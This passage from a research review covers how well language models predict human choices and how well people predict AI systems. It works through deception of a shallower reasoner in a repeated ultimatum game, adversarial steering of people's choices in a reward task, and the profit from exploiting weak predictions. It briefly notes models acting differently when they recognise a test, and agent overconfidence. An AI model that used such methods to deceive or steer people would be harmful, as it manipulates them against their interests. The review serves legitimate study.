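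Other work is even less encouraging. *Evaluating LLM Alignment on Personality Inference from Real-World Interview Data* (2025) reports that most methods agreed poorly with people's measured personality scores. *Large Language Models as Digital Twins* (2026) found that including a person's own writing did not consistently improve predictions, and that longer samples did not reliably reduce the error. The models, which included the now very old GPT-4, did best on people near the middle of each scale, where a guess close to the average is nearly right anyway. Similarly, the Fragile Families teams made their worst errors on children with unusually high or low grades.

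### Predicting the next choice

Psychology experiments often ask people to make the same kind of choice many times, which gives a model a record of each person's recent choices to work from. Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025), in *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, used such records to build Centaur. They further trained Llama 3.1 70B, an open language model, on more than 10 million choices by some 60,000 people in 160 experiments. They tested Centaur on participants who were not in the training data and scored each prediction by −ln(p), where p is the probability the model gave to the person's actual choice.

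Centaur's average score of 0.44 corresponds to giving the actual choice a probability of about 64%. Psychologists' specialised models averaged 0.56 (about 57%), and Llama without the extra training averaged 0.58 (about 56%). Centaur beat the specialised models in all but one experiment.

*Centaur May Have Learned a Shortcut that Explains Away Psychological Tasks* argues that Centaur may rely on patterns in people's past choices rather than on the task in front of them. In four experiments, it kept most of its accuracy when the prompt contained little besides those choices. Oh and Gobet (2026), in *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour*, tested this idea across 27 experiments with models they had trained on the same data as Centaur. Hiding the content of the tasks and the feedback removed about 76% of what the models had gained from training, so past choices alone cannot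 explain their success.

Oh and Gobet also found that models with about a billion parameters or fewer predicted choices in familiar experiments as well as one with 70 billion. They suggest that all the models were close to the limit of how well these choices can be predicted, though they accept that the training method might have held the models back. In 18 unfamiliar experiments, larger models did clearly better, and only three of the fourteen trained models beat the best model without this training.

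A model that predicts a person's next choice well may still fail to predict a whole sequence of choices. *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind* (Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with a game in which one of two options is rewarded more often until the odds swap without warning. A model that always predicts a repeat of the player's last choice will be right on most rounds, but it will never switch options when it plays the game itself. Centaur predicted individual choices well in this game, yet some of its simulated players never adapted to the swap. Anyone using such a model to exploit a person would need to keep observing that person's choices and updating the predictions.

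*Not Even Wrong* (2025) objects that Centaur models behaviour without explaining the thinking behind it. This matters to psychologists, but someone who only wants to profit from predicting a person's next choice doesn't need the explanation. Centaur's simulations can also be useful when the task is close to its training data. *Sparks of In Silico Cognitive Science* (2026) used them to find theories that also held for real people, in a task where each choice was independent of the last.

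### Why some things are easier to predict

Some of the difference between these results comes from the scoring. Predicting the average for everyone gives an R² of 0, while predicting the most common survey answer for everyone gives 59.3% accuracy. A fairer comparison is how much of this baseline error each model removes. The best Fragile Families model removed 19% of the squared error for grades. Park and colleagues' best simulation cut wrong answers from 40.7% to 27.2%, a reduction of a third. Peng and colleagues' twins removed only about 5% of the error.

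The remaining differences have more to do with the tasks. Six years passed between the last Fragile Families records and the grades, long enough for a parent to die or a school to change. A survey answer comes within weeks of the interview, and the next choice in a game comes seconds after the previous one. Many life outcomes also depend on other people's decisions, such as a landlord's decision to evict or an employer's to lay someone off, whereas a survey answer depends only on the respondent. Past behaviour is most informative about behaviour of the same kind, so earlier grades help to predict later ones and past chess moves help to predict the next.

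In chess, the predictor sees the same board as the player, and often only a few moves make sense. None of the people in these studies had a reason to be unpredictable. Players in matching pennies do, and they may be harder to predict than anyone in the studies even though they have only two options.

### What a small edge is worth

A predictor can profit from guesses that are barely better than chance if it makes enough of them. In matching pennies, a player who guesses right 55% of the time wins an average of 0.1 stakes per round. Over 20 rounds that comes to 2 stakes, but luck alone typically moves the result of 20 fair rounds by about 4.5 stakes in either direction. A company that plays 20 rounds against each of 10,000 people can expect to win 20,000 stakes, give or take about 450. It is almost certain to profit, yet hardly any of its opponents could tell from their own results that the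 game was unfair.

Sellers can use weak predictions in the same way, by choosing whom to approach. Suppose an offer costs $1 to send and brings in $20 if the customer accepts, and 5% of people accept. Sending it at random breaks even. If a model can find a group in which 6% accept, each offer makes an average profit of 20 cents, or $200,000 over a million offers, even though 94% of the group say no. For sellers, ranking people by how likely they are to accept matters more than predicting each person's answer correctly, so a twin with a correlation of 0.2 could be worth having. The same arithmetic applies to machines that steer people's choices and to personalised messages.

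The edge still has to exceed the cost of obtaining it. Park and colleagues paid each participant $60 for the interview and the first round of surveys and experiments, which would far exceed a gain of 20 cents per offer, though records that a company already holds cost it much less. Repetition also doesn't help when there is no edge. In the economic games, the closest thing to bargaining in these studies, a model given two hours of interview and a long survey was no more accurate than predicting the average choice for everyone.

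## How well do people predict AI systems?

Researchers measure simulatability, which is how accurately an observer can predict a system's outputs on new inputs. The observer does not need to know how the system works inside. For example, most people could guess whether a language model would classify a post as political, though nobody could trace the billions of numbers behind its answer.

### Predicting what an algorithm will show

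*People Can Accurately Predict Behavior of Complex Algorithms* (Popowski, Vasconcelos and colleagues, 2026) proposes that people can predict an algorithm if and only if it is available, compact and aligned. An available algorithm uses a concept that comes readily to mind, such as the number of likes on a post rather than the number of commas. A compact algorithm follows a single idea. Likes, views and retweets can count as one idea because people already group them as "engagement", but a formula that adds recency and subtracts toxicity is not compact. An aligned algorithm applies its concept as the person would, so a ranking by humour is not aligned for someone who finds different posts funny.

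They tested this on 1,250 people in the United States and 25 algorithms for ranking social media posts. Each participant saw a feed of political posts sorted by one algorithm, without any description of the algorithm. After some practice with feedback, they guessed which of two new posts it would rank higher. Accuracy averaged 85% for algorithms that met all three conditions and 54% for the rest, compared with 50% for random guessing. Participants' accuracy was 79.6% for the least predictable algorithm that met all the conditions and 61.6% for the most predictable one that didn't.

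Technical complexity mattered much less. People could predict a deep-learning model that ranked posts by toxicity, but not a simple count of words like "I" and "my". Failures came mostly from not finding the rule rather than from applying it badly. Participants who described the rule exactly were right 97.5% of the time, compared with 55% for those whose description was completely wrong. Even when the algorithm ignored engagement, 44% of participants thought engagement played a part.

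A wrong theory can also work for a while. One participant put the shorter post first and scored 87%, although the algorithm she was predicting used a ratio of likes, retweets and views. Her shortcut would stop working if popular posts became longer, and she could not have known this from her score.

The 85% figure is probably generous, because each test paired a post that the algorithm ranked very high with one that it ranked very low, and closer pairs would be harder to predict. The algorithms also stayed the same throughout, whereas a language model may act differently if it recognises a test. The result for the alignment condition is partly true by definition, since anyone who knows a concept and applies it as the algorithm does will predict correctly. The more informative results are that people could often discover the concept from examples alone, and that failing one condition hurt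 predictions nearly as much as failing all three.

### Explanations and confidence

A chatbot answers questions on almost any subject, so no single concept covers its behaviour. Its own explanations might help people predict it. Researchers test this by measuring counterfactual simulatability. They show someone a question and the model's answer, then change the question and ask what the model will answer now. The participant has to predict the model's answer even if it is wrong. The researchers then repeat the test with the model's explanation of its first answer on display, and calculate

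gain = accuracy with the explanation − accuracy without it.

Hong and Roth (2026) ran this test in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* with 28 people and yes-or-no questions that GPT-4 had answered. Accuracy rose only from 61.4% to 63.4%, but participants' average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 out of 5. The results depended on how the researchers had changed the question.

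| Change to the question | Example | Accuracy without explanation | Accuracy with explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Added context | Whether an animal is a good pet, then whether it is if it's a wild tiger | 76% | 82% |
| Replaced a key term | Whether a cheetah can outrun a car, then a sports car | 76% | 80% |
| Changed a quantity | Whether all birds fly, then whether some do | 82% | 84% |
| Reversed an assumption | Whether France's king visited Berlin, then whether a president would if France had one instead | 36% | 40% |
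| New question by GPT-3.5 | – | 56% | 54% |
| New question by GPT-4 | – | 46% | 47% |
| New question by Llama 3.3 | – | 58% | 58% |

With 100 questions of each type, gains this small may be due to chance. On questions with a reversed assumption, people did worse than a coin toss, with or without the explanation.

Explanations helped when they stated a rule that also settled the new question, and did harm when they were persuasive but irrelevant. Hong and Roth give an example of how a plausible detail can turn a correct prediction into a wrong one. GPT-4's explanation had compared mail carriers with people in more dangerous jobs, and a participant took this as a sign of how it would judge police officers. The sample was small, and newer models' explanations may be more useful, but a reader's growing confidence is poor evidence that an explanation has helped.

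### When a language model stands in for the human

Studies with people are slow and expensive, so researchers often use another language model to make the predictions. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) reports that models' explanations raised the accuracy of these predictors by 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points. For the best models, the explanations corrected about a third of the wrong predictions.

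People may benefit less than language models do. On Hong and Roth's test, average accuracy rose by about 15 points for the stronger of two language models and 31 for the weaker. People gained 2 points, though on a smaller set of questions. When people and a language model had the same answers to predict, their predictions matched only about 60% of the time, not much more than the 50% expected from two coin tosses.

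An automated predictor may also succeed without using the explanation. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (Poché, Jourdan and colleagues, 2026) tested how well language models could predict the choices of classifiers, which sort texts into categories such as the profession a biography describes. The researchers arranged the test so that the classifier was wrong on half of the texts, so a predictor that always picked the correct category would score 50%. Language models given only the task and the category names, with no information about the classifier, scored above 70% on several datasets. Even if they matched every correct choice, they must also have matched at least two-fifths of the mistakes (0.2/0.5). The same texts may be hard for different models to classify.

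Researchers have tried to prevent this by replacing the category names with labels such as "Class 0". To test whether that worked, Poché and colleagues added a sham explanation that only linked "Class 0" to "surgeon". It outscored all the real explanation methods, though it contained nothing about how the classifier reached its decisions. An explanation can therefore get a high automated score by revealing what the labels stand for.

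### Judging where a model will succeed

A user often needs to know only whether a model will get a task right. In *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024) studied how people predict this from the model's earlier answers. They define the human generalisation function, b(x | x′), as a person's estimate, after seeing how a model answered question x′, of the probability that it will answer question x correctly. They collected 18,972 such judgements on questions from 79 tasks. For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, seeing the model's answer to one did not change how people expected it to do on the other.

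Users' inferences about a model's abilities can make a more capable model less reliable in use. Suppose one model can do only arithmetic, and a user who realises this asks it only arithmetic questions, which it always answers correctly. A second model can do arithmetic and multivariable calculus but not single-variable calculus. The user sees it solve some hard problems and concludes that it can do all mathematics. If the user then asks equal numbers of questions of all three kinds, the second model gets a third of them wrong.

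Vafa and colleagues scored eight models on how well their successes and failures matched people's estimates. GPT-4 scored highest, at 0.569, for users willing to rely on an answer they think is more than 50% likely to be right. For users who need to be 99% sure, GPT-4 scored lowest, at 0.379, and the much weaker Alpaca scored highest, at 0.392. At that threshold, the score is close to the average doubt people felt about questions the model got wrong, so people were only about one percentage point less doubtful of GPT-4's errors than of Alpaca's. The doubt figures are also predictions from a small language model trained on people's survey answers. The results suggest that GPT-4's errors were no easier to foresee than Alpaca's, but they are weaker evidence that GPT-4's were much harder to foresee.

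Dreyfuss and Raux (2024), in *Human Learning about AI*, found one reason for such errors. They gave ChatGPT 3.5 414 school mathematics problems. It got 82% right, compared with 67% for the average person, and its mistakes were unrelated to how hard people found each problem. Participants still expected it to do worse on problems that people find hard, though this effect was about half as strong as when they predicted another person's results.

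In a second experiment, participants chose 60 times whether to give a problem to a person or to the AI, and saw the result each time. People solved 78% of the easy problems and 23% of the hard ones, while the AI solved 66% of both. The best policy was therefore to give people the easy problems and the AI the hard ones. Participants then had to set a policy for ten more problems of each kind, and 34% gave all 20 to the AI. That policy would average 13.2 correct answers, compared with 14.4 for the best policy. The loss is modest, and the researchers had chosen success rates that made this mistake likely.

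When the researchers presented the AI as a plain "black box", without a name or a typewriter effect, that share fell to 15% and the share of participants who chose the best policy rose from 55% to 73%. Designs that make a chatbot seem human may therefore make it harder to predict, because they encourage users to expect human patterns of success and failure.

### Expecting a machine to choose like a person

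People make a similar mistake about decisions that have no right answer. In *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment*, He, Shorrer and Xia (2025) paid 300 people to predict what GPT-4o would choose for a user in ten economic problems, such as how many tokens to bet or give to a stranger. In every problem, the average prediction was much closer to the average human choice than to GPT-4o's. Participants' predictions also leaned towards their own choices. Another 300 people, who predicted other participants' choices, leaned towards their own about as much but were substantially more accurate, which suggests that people's own choices are a better guide to other humans than to GPT-4o.

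He and colleagues describe the error with two numbers:

expected AI choice = ρ × own choice + (1 − ρ) × average human choice + r × AI's deviation from the human average.

The number ρ measures how far people project their own preferences onto the AI, and r is the share of the difference between the AI and people that people anticipate. An accurate predictor would have ρ = 0 and r = 1.

If r is below 1, improving the AI can leave its user worse off. Suppose a user has to pick a number and loses the square of her distance from the best one. If she picks without studying the problem, she loses 1 on average. The AI misses by 2.1, but she expects it to miss by half that. She therefore expects delegating to lose her 1.05², or 1.10, and rightly decides against it. An update then cuts the AI's miss to 1.9. Now she expects to lose 0.95², or 0.90, so she delegates unless studying the problem would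 lose her less. If she delegates, she actually loses 1.9², or 3.61.

People sometimes expect a model to behave differently from a person, but they can adjust in the wrong direction. Seventy-two students played the two-thirds beauty contest with two opponents each in *Humans expect rationality and cooperation from LLM opponents in strategic games* (Barak and Costa-Gomes, 2025). They chose 29 on average against other students and 23 against ChatGPT and Claude. The share who chose 0 rose from 4.2% against students to 15.3% against the models. Of the 11 students who chose 0 against the models, six cited the models' reasoning ability, and four expected them to cooperate so that everyone could share the prize.

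Both models, ChatGPT 3.5 and Claude 2, chose 50, which is higher than the students' average when they played each other. Students who overestimated the models were not at a disadvantage, because any guess below 50 beats two guesses of 50. If the third player chooses 0, for example, two-thirds of the average is 22.2, which is closer to 0 than to 50.

Practice may explain part of the drop from 29 to 23, because everyone played against people first. Without the one session that began with this version of the game, the difference shrinks to 4.1 and could be due to chance. The models have also changed, and the students' expectations would better suit the recent ones that Zhang and Sarkar tested. A user's expectations of a model can become more or less accurate with each new version, even if the user learns nothing.

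### Does experience help?

People predict a particular AI system better after seeing its results, but some bias remains. In *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (Kelly, Kumar and colleagues, 2023), 203 people estimated how an AI or another person would score on sets of 12 trivia questions. Participants who saw no results expected the AI to beat their own score by 3 points and another person to beat it by 0.8. Those who saw the real scores after each set adjusted their estimates quickly over the first four to six sets and slowly after that. After 16 sets, they still rated high-scoring AIs about 0.6 points above people who performed equally well.

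There is less evidence that general experience with chatbots helps people predict them. A study by He and colleagues found no sign that experienced users predicted GPT-4o's choices more accurately. In *Cognitive offloading and the speedup illusion in human-AI interaction* (Yu, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), 401 people forecast how long small tasks would take, and 836 others did the tasks, either alone or with GPT-4o. The forecasts for working alone were accurate to within about three seconds on average. With GPT-4o, the tasks took almost a minute longer than forecast, and people who used AI often were no better at forecasting than those who didn't.

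People's predictions were furthest off on a logic puzzle, which they expected to finish more than two minutes faster with GPT-4o. They took nearly two minutes longer, mostly because they had to read a long and confusing answer. Across all tasks, GPT-4o took about three seconds to respond, so people were mainly misjudging how long they would spend writing prompts and reading replies. Estimating that time is a different skill from predicting what the model will do. People also make this mistake on larger tasks. Becker, Rush, Barnes and Rein reported in 2025 that AI assistance had slowed coding by 19%, although people had expected it to make them faster.

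AI agents, which carry out long tasks on their own, give users more to predict. Few studies have directly measured how well users predict an agent's success. *Why Johnny Can't Use Agents* (2025) observed first-time users but did not score their predictions. These users generally did not know what to expect after sending a prompt. Some entered only the first step of a task, planning to add the rest later, and the agent treated that step as the whole task.

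People cannot safely rely on an agent's own forecast instead. *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026) found that some agents gave themselves a 77% chance of success on tasks they completed only 22% of the time. Asking the agents to look for bugs produced the most realistic estimates. Agents' estimates before starting a task also tended to separate successes from failures better than their reviews of the finished work, although the difference was not always statistically clear. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (2025) found that every model tested remained overconfident after failing repeatedly, though some, particularly Claude models, became much less so.

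## How does a deeper reasoner take advantage of a shallower one?

One way a deeper reasoner can profit from predicting another agent's choices is to reason a step further than that agent does. It works out what the other agent will conclude from each possible move, then picks the moves that lead the other agent to a wrong conclusion. The other agent can lose this way even if it processes all its evidence correctly.

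### Why a shallow reasoner cannot represent a deeper one

Formal models of theory of mind represent beliefs in layers. A level-0 agent reacts to events without modelling anyone. A level-1 agent treats others as level-0 agents and infers what they want from what they do. A level-2 agent treats others as level-1 agents, so it models both what they want and what they currently believe about it.

Suppose a level-1 agent tried to represent a level-2 opponent. The opponent's thinking includes a complete level-1 agent, including its beliefs, so the level-1 agent would need a model of itself inside its model of the opponent. That inner self would need to contain the same model of the opponent, and so on without end. A finite hierarchy avoids this regress by stopping at a fixed depth, so the level-1 agent never considers that its opponent might be level-2.

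More evidence doesn't help, because Bayes' rule can't raise the probability of an explanation that the agent started with at zero. This limit applies to agents that predict others only through nested beliefs of this kind. An agent that also keeps count of past choices can partly get around it, and people can learn to reason a step deeper as a game goes on.

### The sender that passes for random

In *Mitigating Deception in a Cognitive Hierarchy with Off-Policy Counterfactual Anomaly Detection*, Alon, Barnby and colleagues (2024) simulated how a deeper agent can exploit this blind spot. (They number the levels from −1, one lower than this report does.) Their example is an ultimatum game repeated for 12 rounds. In each round, a sender gets 1 unit of money and offers the receiver a share of it, in steps of a tenth. If the receiver accepts, they split the money as offered; otherwise, neither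 gets anything.

The receiver is a level-1 agent that knows of three kinds of sender, all level 0. One makes offers at random. Of the other two, one wants to keep at least 10% of the money and the other at least 50%. These "threshold" senders open with an offer close to zero and raise it after each refusal, until the receiver accepts or they reach their limit. The receiver recognises them from their low first offers and keeps refusing until the offers stop improving. A random sender's next offer doesn't depend on the reply, so refusing achieves nothing and the receiver's best policy is to accept any offer.

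A level-2 sender can simulate all of this. It wants the receiver to accept low offers, which the receiver will do only if it thinks the sender is random. So the sender opens with a fairly generous offer, which a threshold sender would hardly ever make. The receiver updates its beliefs by Bayes' rule:

P(type | offer) = P(offer | type) × P(type) / P(offer).

Suppose the receiver starts out thinking the three sender types are equally likely, and expects each of the two threshold types to open with an offer as high as 0.5 only 0.4% of the time. A random sender chooses among eleven possible offers, so it opens with 0.5 9.1% of the time. If the first offer is 0.5, the receiver's estimate of the probability that the sender is random rises from 33% to 9.1/(9.1 + 0.4 + 0.4), or 92%.

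The sender then cuts its offers sharply, and the receiver keeps accepting. Low offers don't count against the random explanation, because a random sender makes every offer with the same probability, 1/11, so the sequence 0.5, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 is as likely as 0.5, 0.3, 0.9, 0.2. But a threshold sender would not have lowered an offer that the receiver had just accepted.

The update goes wrong because it only compares the three explanations with each other, and all three are bad. A truly random sender would make eleven offers of 0.2 or less in a row in fewer than one game in a million. The receiver has no fourth explanation to consider, but it could notice that something is wrong, and Alon and colleagues base their proposed defence on this.

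On average, a deceptive sender that wanted at least 10% of the money for itself kept 40% more than the receiver expected, and one that wanted at least half kept 70% more. The receiver didn't change its behaviour in response. The gain comes from the extra level of reasoning rather than from the sender's private knowledge of how much it wants to keep, because the simple threshold senders have the same knowledge and end up making concessions.

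The simulation shows that this kind of deception can work, but not how often it would. The receiver had only three explanations to choose from, and the sender knew exactly how the receiver reasoned. A sender that misjudged its opponent could also give money away in the generous opening offer and get nothing in return.

### When an extra step loses

Misjudging an opponent's depth can make a deep reasoner do worse than a shallow one. In a beauty contest, the winner is the player whose guess is closest to two-thirds of the average guess. If the average in a large contest is 35, the target is 23.3. A level-2 player chooses 22.2 and misses by 1.1, while a level-3 player chooses 14.8 and misses by 8.5. A player who reasons to the equilibrium of 0 misses by 23.3, almost as much as someone who picks 50 without thinking. The best depth is one step more than the other players', so the advantage comes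 from knowing how deeply they reason.

The cost of overestimating them depends on the size of the group. Suppose you choose 0 and the other n − 1 players all choose the same number a. The target is then

(2/3) × a(n − 1)/n,

and you win if this is less than a/2, which is true only when n is below 4. With four players everyone ties, and with five or more you lose to all the others. This is why the students who overestimated ChatGPT and Claude in three-player games got away with it.

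In other games the penalty is immediate. Zhang and Sarkar built several games to measure language models' reasoning, including one in which two players each choose a whole number from 50 to 70. Each receives that many points, plus 24 for choosing two below the opponent or 8 for choosing one below. An opponent who doesn't think strategically picks 70, and the best reply is 68, which earns 92 points. A player who wrongly assumes that this opponent has reasoned one step, and so expects 68, picks 66. That earns only 66 points, fewer than the 70 the player would get by ignoring the opponent and picking 70.

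The four language models in the experiment tended to make this mistake when they had to work out the opponent's level from its past moves. When the opponent was not strategic, they usually identified its move correctly in their written reasoning, but then went several steps beyond the best reply.

A deep reasoner may also be easier to predict than someone who hardly reasons. *Strategizing with AI* (Alekseenko, Dagaev and colleagues, 2025) describes an earlier experiment in which 72% of participants felt they could predict a game theorist's choices better than a granny's. The same share preferred to play against the game theorist.

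### Why the gains fade

Computer simulations suggest that most of the benefit of theory of mind comes from its first two orders. First-order theory of mind means considering what the other party wants and believes, and second-order means considering what it thinks others want and believe. In *Agent-based models for higher-order theory of mind*, de Weerd, Verbrugge and Verheij (2014) simulated agents that traded with one another. First-order reasoning led to better trades, and second-order reasoning improved them further because an agent could take into account the competing offers that others might make. The gains diminished above the second order, as they had in the group's simulations of more abstract games.

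Diminishing returns could explain why people evolved to reason only a few steps ahead. *How much does it help to know what she knows you know?* (2013) studied the evolution of such reasoning in four competitive games. Suppose that third-order reasoning adds g to an agent's payoff against second-order opponents and nothing against anyone else, while the time and effort it takes always reduce the payoff by c. It then raises the agent's average payoff only if the share of second-order opponents is greater than c/g. Natural selection would not favour third-order reasoning until second-order opponents were common enough, and each further step depends in the same way on enough opponents having taken the previous one.

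### People facing weaker and stronger opponents

Most people seem to have the opposite problem and reason too little. To study this, Gill and Prowse (2016), in *Cognitive Ability, Character Skills, and Learning to Play Equilibrium*, gave 780 students a Raven test, a set of visual puzzles that measures analytic intelligence. They split each session into a top and bottom half by score and put the students into groups of three. Everyone knew which half the other two came from. Each group played ten rounds of a beauty contest, with a target of 70% of the average and a prize of $6 a round.

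In the first round, students from the top and bottom halves chose almost the same numbers, averaging 42.9 and 43.6. Differences appeared as they learned about each other. In mixed groups, students from the top half earned $3.56 more over the ten rounds than those from the bottom half. Average earnings were $20. Both halves chose similar numbers on average over all ten rounds, so the stronger students did better by choosing the right number at the right time, not simply by guessing lower.

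To estimate how deeply the students reasoned, Gill and Prowse treated a player who copies the previous round's average as level 0. Each further level multiplies that number by 0.7. After an average of 20, for example, a level-1 player chooses 14 and a level-2 player about 10. The estimated average levels were:

| | In groups from one half | In mixed groups |
|---|---|---|
| Top half | 1.97 | 1.76 |
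| Bottom half | 1.63 | 1.52 |

Students from the top half reasoned more deeply when both opponents also came from the top half. Students from the bottom half showed no clear response to their opponents' ability. About 60% of top-half students in mixed groups moved up a level during the game, compared with 28% of bottom-half students.

A Raven score measures general ability, so the difference in earnings doesn't by itself show that the winners modelled their opponents better. Their adjustment to stronger opponents is more direct evidence, because it required them to use what they knew about the other players. Agreeable and emotionally stable students also did better, and Gill and Prowse note that psychologists have linked agreeableness to better theory of mind.

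The researchers estimate that students in mixed groups could have earned considerably more by playing at the best level for their situation: $4.61 for the top half and $7.75 for the bottom half. They generally reasoned less deeply than would have paid best. A low guess carries little risk in a group of three, so deeper reasoning might not pay as well in a larger group.

### The Colonel Blotto tournaments

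In Colonel Blotto games, two players divide a fixed budget among several battlefields, and whoever commits more to a battlefield wins it. No single division beats all others, so success depends on guessing what opponents will do. In *Not Yet*, Dagaev, Ivanov and colleagues (2026) ran three such tournaments, in which each entry divided 100 campaign trips among nine states. Every entry played every other entry once, and whoever won more states won the match.

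About 200 people entered each tournament. The first was for people only, the second also had one entry from each of several language models, and the third had 207 entries from people and 207 from 26 models. People took all of the top ten places in both tournaments that included models.

Dagaev and colleagues count an even split, with 11 trips to eight states and 12 to the ninth, as level 0. A player who expects many even splits can give up one state and send an extra trip to each of the others, which is level 1. A player who expects level 1 opponents can give up a second state, and so on. The researchers infer a player's level from the number of "strong" states, those with more than 11 trips. The table shows the average number of states people's entries won per match.

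| Strong states | Level | First tournament (people only) | Third tournament (half models) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 3.47 | 3.29 |
| 8 | 1 | 4.36 | 5.62 |
| 7 | 2 | 4.47 | 5.58 |
| 6 | 3 | 4.57 | 5.20 |
| 5 | 4 | 4.66 | 4.86 |
| 4 | 5+ | 4.76 | 4.54 |
| 3 | 5+ | 4.13 | 3.98 |
| 2 | 5+ | 2.77 | 2.82 |

Against other people, entries with four strong states won the most states. When models made up half the field, entries with eight strong states did best. The models' entries were much closer to an even split than people's. Only 19% of them had five strong states, compared with 48% of people's, and the published percentages imply that more than a quarter had no strong states at all. About 43% of the models' numbers ended in a 1, probably because 100 divided by nine is about 11. A player who knew this could have won eight states by sending 12 trips to each.

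But an 8–1 win counts no more than a 5–4 win, and only three people in the third tournament had eight strong states. Measured by matches won, level 4 was best throughout, with 34 to 44 more points than level 0, while levels 1 to 3 had no clear advantage. The level also describes only the shape of an entry, since people may have arrived at the same numbers by different reasoning.

People won because they had a good rule of thumb for this game, not because they had a better model of the language models. The rule was to concentrate on five states and send a few trips to the others in case the opponent had neglected them. People changed their entries little from one tournament to the next, and some of the same entries did well in all three.

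Scores also varied widely between models. The results of the third tournament imply that the average human entry earned about 238 points and the average model entry about 175. But Gemini 2.5 Pro averaged 294 points, Grok 4 291, GPT-5 277 and o3 268, all better than the average person but not the best people. The five weakest models, with 1 billion to 32 billion parameters, averaged less than 100. All the models date from 2025 or earlier and answered a single prompt, with no chance to learn from earlier matches.

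### How deeply language models reason

Measurements of language models' depth disagree, partly because the models differ so much. *Game-theory behaviour of large language models* put its simulated players between levels 0 and 1 in the beauty contest, below most people. Alekseenko and colleagues found that five models from 2024 and 2025 reasoned more deeply than people. In a two-thirds contest, 18 undergraduates had averaged 36.7, which makes the target 24.5. GPT-4o and its smaller version guessed about 22 on average, Claude Sonnet 4 guessed 16.2, Gemini 2.5 Flash 14.9 and Llama 4 Maverick 2.8. Guesses closer to the equilibrium were therefore further from the target.

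Model size explains some of the disagreement. In the same contest, the average guess of older Llama models fell from 53 for a version with 1 billion parameters to 17.7 for one with 405 billion. The wording of the instructions also matters. A paraphrase raised the smaller GPT-4o's average from 22 to 34 and halved Gemini's.

The five models adjusted their guesses to descriptions of their opponents. Claude Sonnet 4 guessed 27.9 against people who scored low on a test of careful thinking and 8.5 against people who scored high, and the other four also guessed lower against the high scorers. But none reliably chose 0 in a two-player contest, where 0 can never lose because the lower number is always closer to the target. The models failed to analyse the game, since choosing 0 there requires no model of the opponent.

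Di Cagno and Lin (2025) found in *How do individuals interact with AI advisor in strategic reasoning?* that participants reasoned more deeply when their opponents had help from an AI, because they overestimated what the AI could do.

A model that always reasons to the same depth is easy to exploit once another agent works out that depth. In *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games*, Teo (2026) argues that language models behave this way, with a depth that depends on their size. In a repeated game where players pay into a shared pot, people usually contribute less as the rounds go by, but the models' contributions stayed flat or rose. The models also didn't cut their contributions in the last round, when nobody could punish them later. Teo tested only the Qwen 2.5 family, which is now old, so newer models may adapt better.

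The models that Zhang and Sarkar tested in 2026 can follow much longer chains of reasoning than people can. In comparable experiments, people reach about four steps at most. The researchers used unfamiliar games so that the models could not repeat published answers. When Claude Sonnet 4.6 was given a description of the opponent's depth and still made an error, it had usually calculated each best response correctly but stopped after the wrong number of steps.

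Inferring the opponent's depth from past moves was much harder. Accuracy was higher when a model's written reasoning considered what the opponent expected it to do, rising from 19% to 40% for Sonnet, from 12% to 30% for Qwen, from 10% to 21% for DeepSeek and from 16% to 21% for Gemma. These may partly have been easier cases, and Sonnet reasoned this way in only 6% of trials. For these models, the main difficulty in exploiting a shallower player is finding out how that player thinks, and a long record of the player's choices is one way to do that.

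## Can a machine steer people using a learned model of their choices?

Even a simple machine can learn something useful from a record of someone's choices. In the 1950s, David Hagelbarger and Claude Shannon of Bell Labs each built a machine that played matching pennies. *SEER, A SEquence Extrapolating Robot* (Hagelbarger, 1956) describes Hagelbarger's, which was made of relays and played against people. It classified each situation by three features of recent play, including whether it had won or lost the round before last, and looked for regularities in what happened next. A player who usually switches sides after losing, for example, gives such a machine an edge. Breazu, Volovici and colleagues (2020) rebuilt both machines in software for *On Hagelbarger's and Shannon's matching pennies playing machines* and confirmed the common claim that Shannon's, though simpler, beats Hagelbarger's.

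These machines could only exploit habits that people already had. A machine that also controls what people experience can change their habits.

### Training against an imitation

Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan (2020), in *Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making*, trained a machine to steer people by letting it practise on a model of their choices, because practising on the people themselves would take far too long. To build the model, they first recorded people doing a task under ordinary conditions. They then used the records to train a recurrent neural network to predict each person's next choice. This kind of network keeps a running summary of what has happened so far.

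They then froze the network and trained a second system, the adversary, to control it. The adversary set what the imitation saw or won on each trial, and earned points when the imitation did what the researchers wanted. Finally, they tested the adversary on people. In two of the three tasks, the imitation received each person's choices during the session and passed its running summary to the adversary.

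In the first task, people chose repeatedly between a square on the left and one on the right, and won a cent whenever a smiley face appeared. Before each choice, the adversary decided whether each square would pay. It aimed to make people prefer one square, the target, but had to put exactly 25 rewards on each over the whole task. Someone who always picked the same square would therefore win 25 cents, whichever square it was. Yet 157 online participants chose the target 70% of the time on average.

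Simulated games against the imitation, which had learned from 484 other people, show how the adversary did this. In one game, it began by rewarding the target every time until the imitation settled on it. It then put rewards on the other square when the imitation was unlikely to choose it, so these rewards counted towards the required 25 but went uncollected. Meanwhile, it rewarded the target only occasionally, which maintained the preference and left rewards for later. If the imitation began choosing the other square, the adversary used a burst of target rewards to bring it back.

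In another game, the imitation tended to return to the target right after trying the other square and getting no reward. The adversary left the other square unrewarded each time the imitation tried it, then put a reward there on the next trial, when the imitation had already gone back to the target.

### The cost of using the wrong model

Dezfouli and colleagues also trained an adversary against an imitation of Q-learning, a standard algorithm that keeps an estimate Q of each option's value. After choosing an option and receiving r (1 for a reward, 0 for none), a simple Q-learner changes its estimate for that option to

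Q + α(r − Q),

where α sets how fast it learns. This adversary used different tactics. In the first half of the task it paid the target only a few times and the other square never, which kept the chance of choosing the target at 70% to 80%. Near the end it used up the other square's rewards.

The researchers then swapped the two adversaries. The table shows how often each opponent chose the target, with 50% meaning no preference.

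| Adversary trained against | Imitation of Q-learning | Imitation of people | Real people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation of Q-learning | 73.8% | 58.1% | not tested |
| Imitation of people | 55.2% | 76.4% | 70% |

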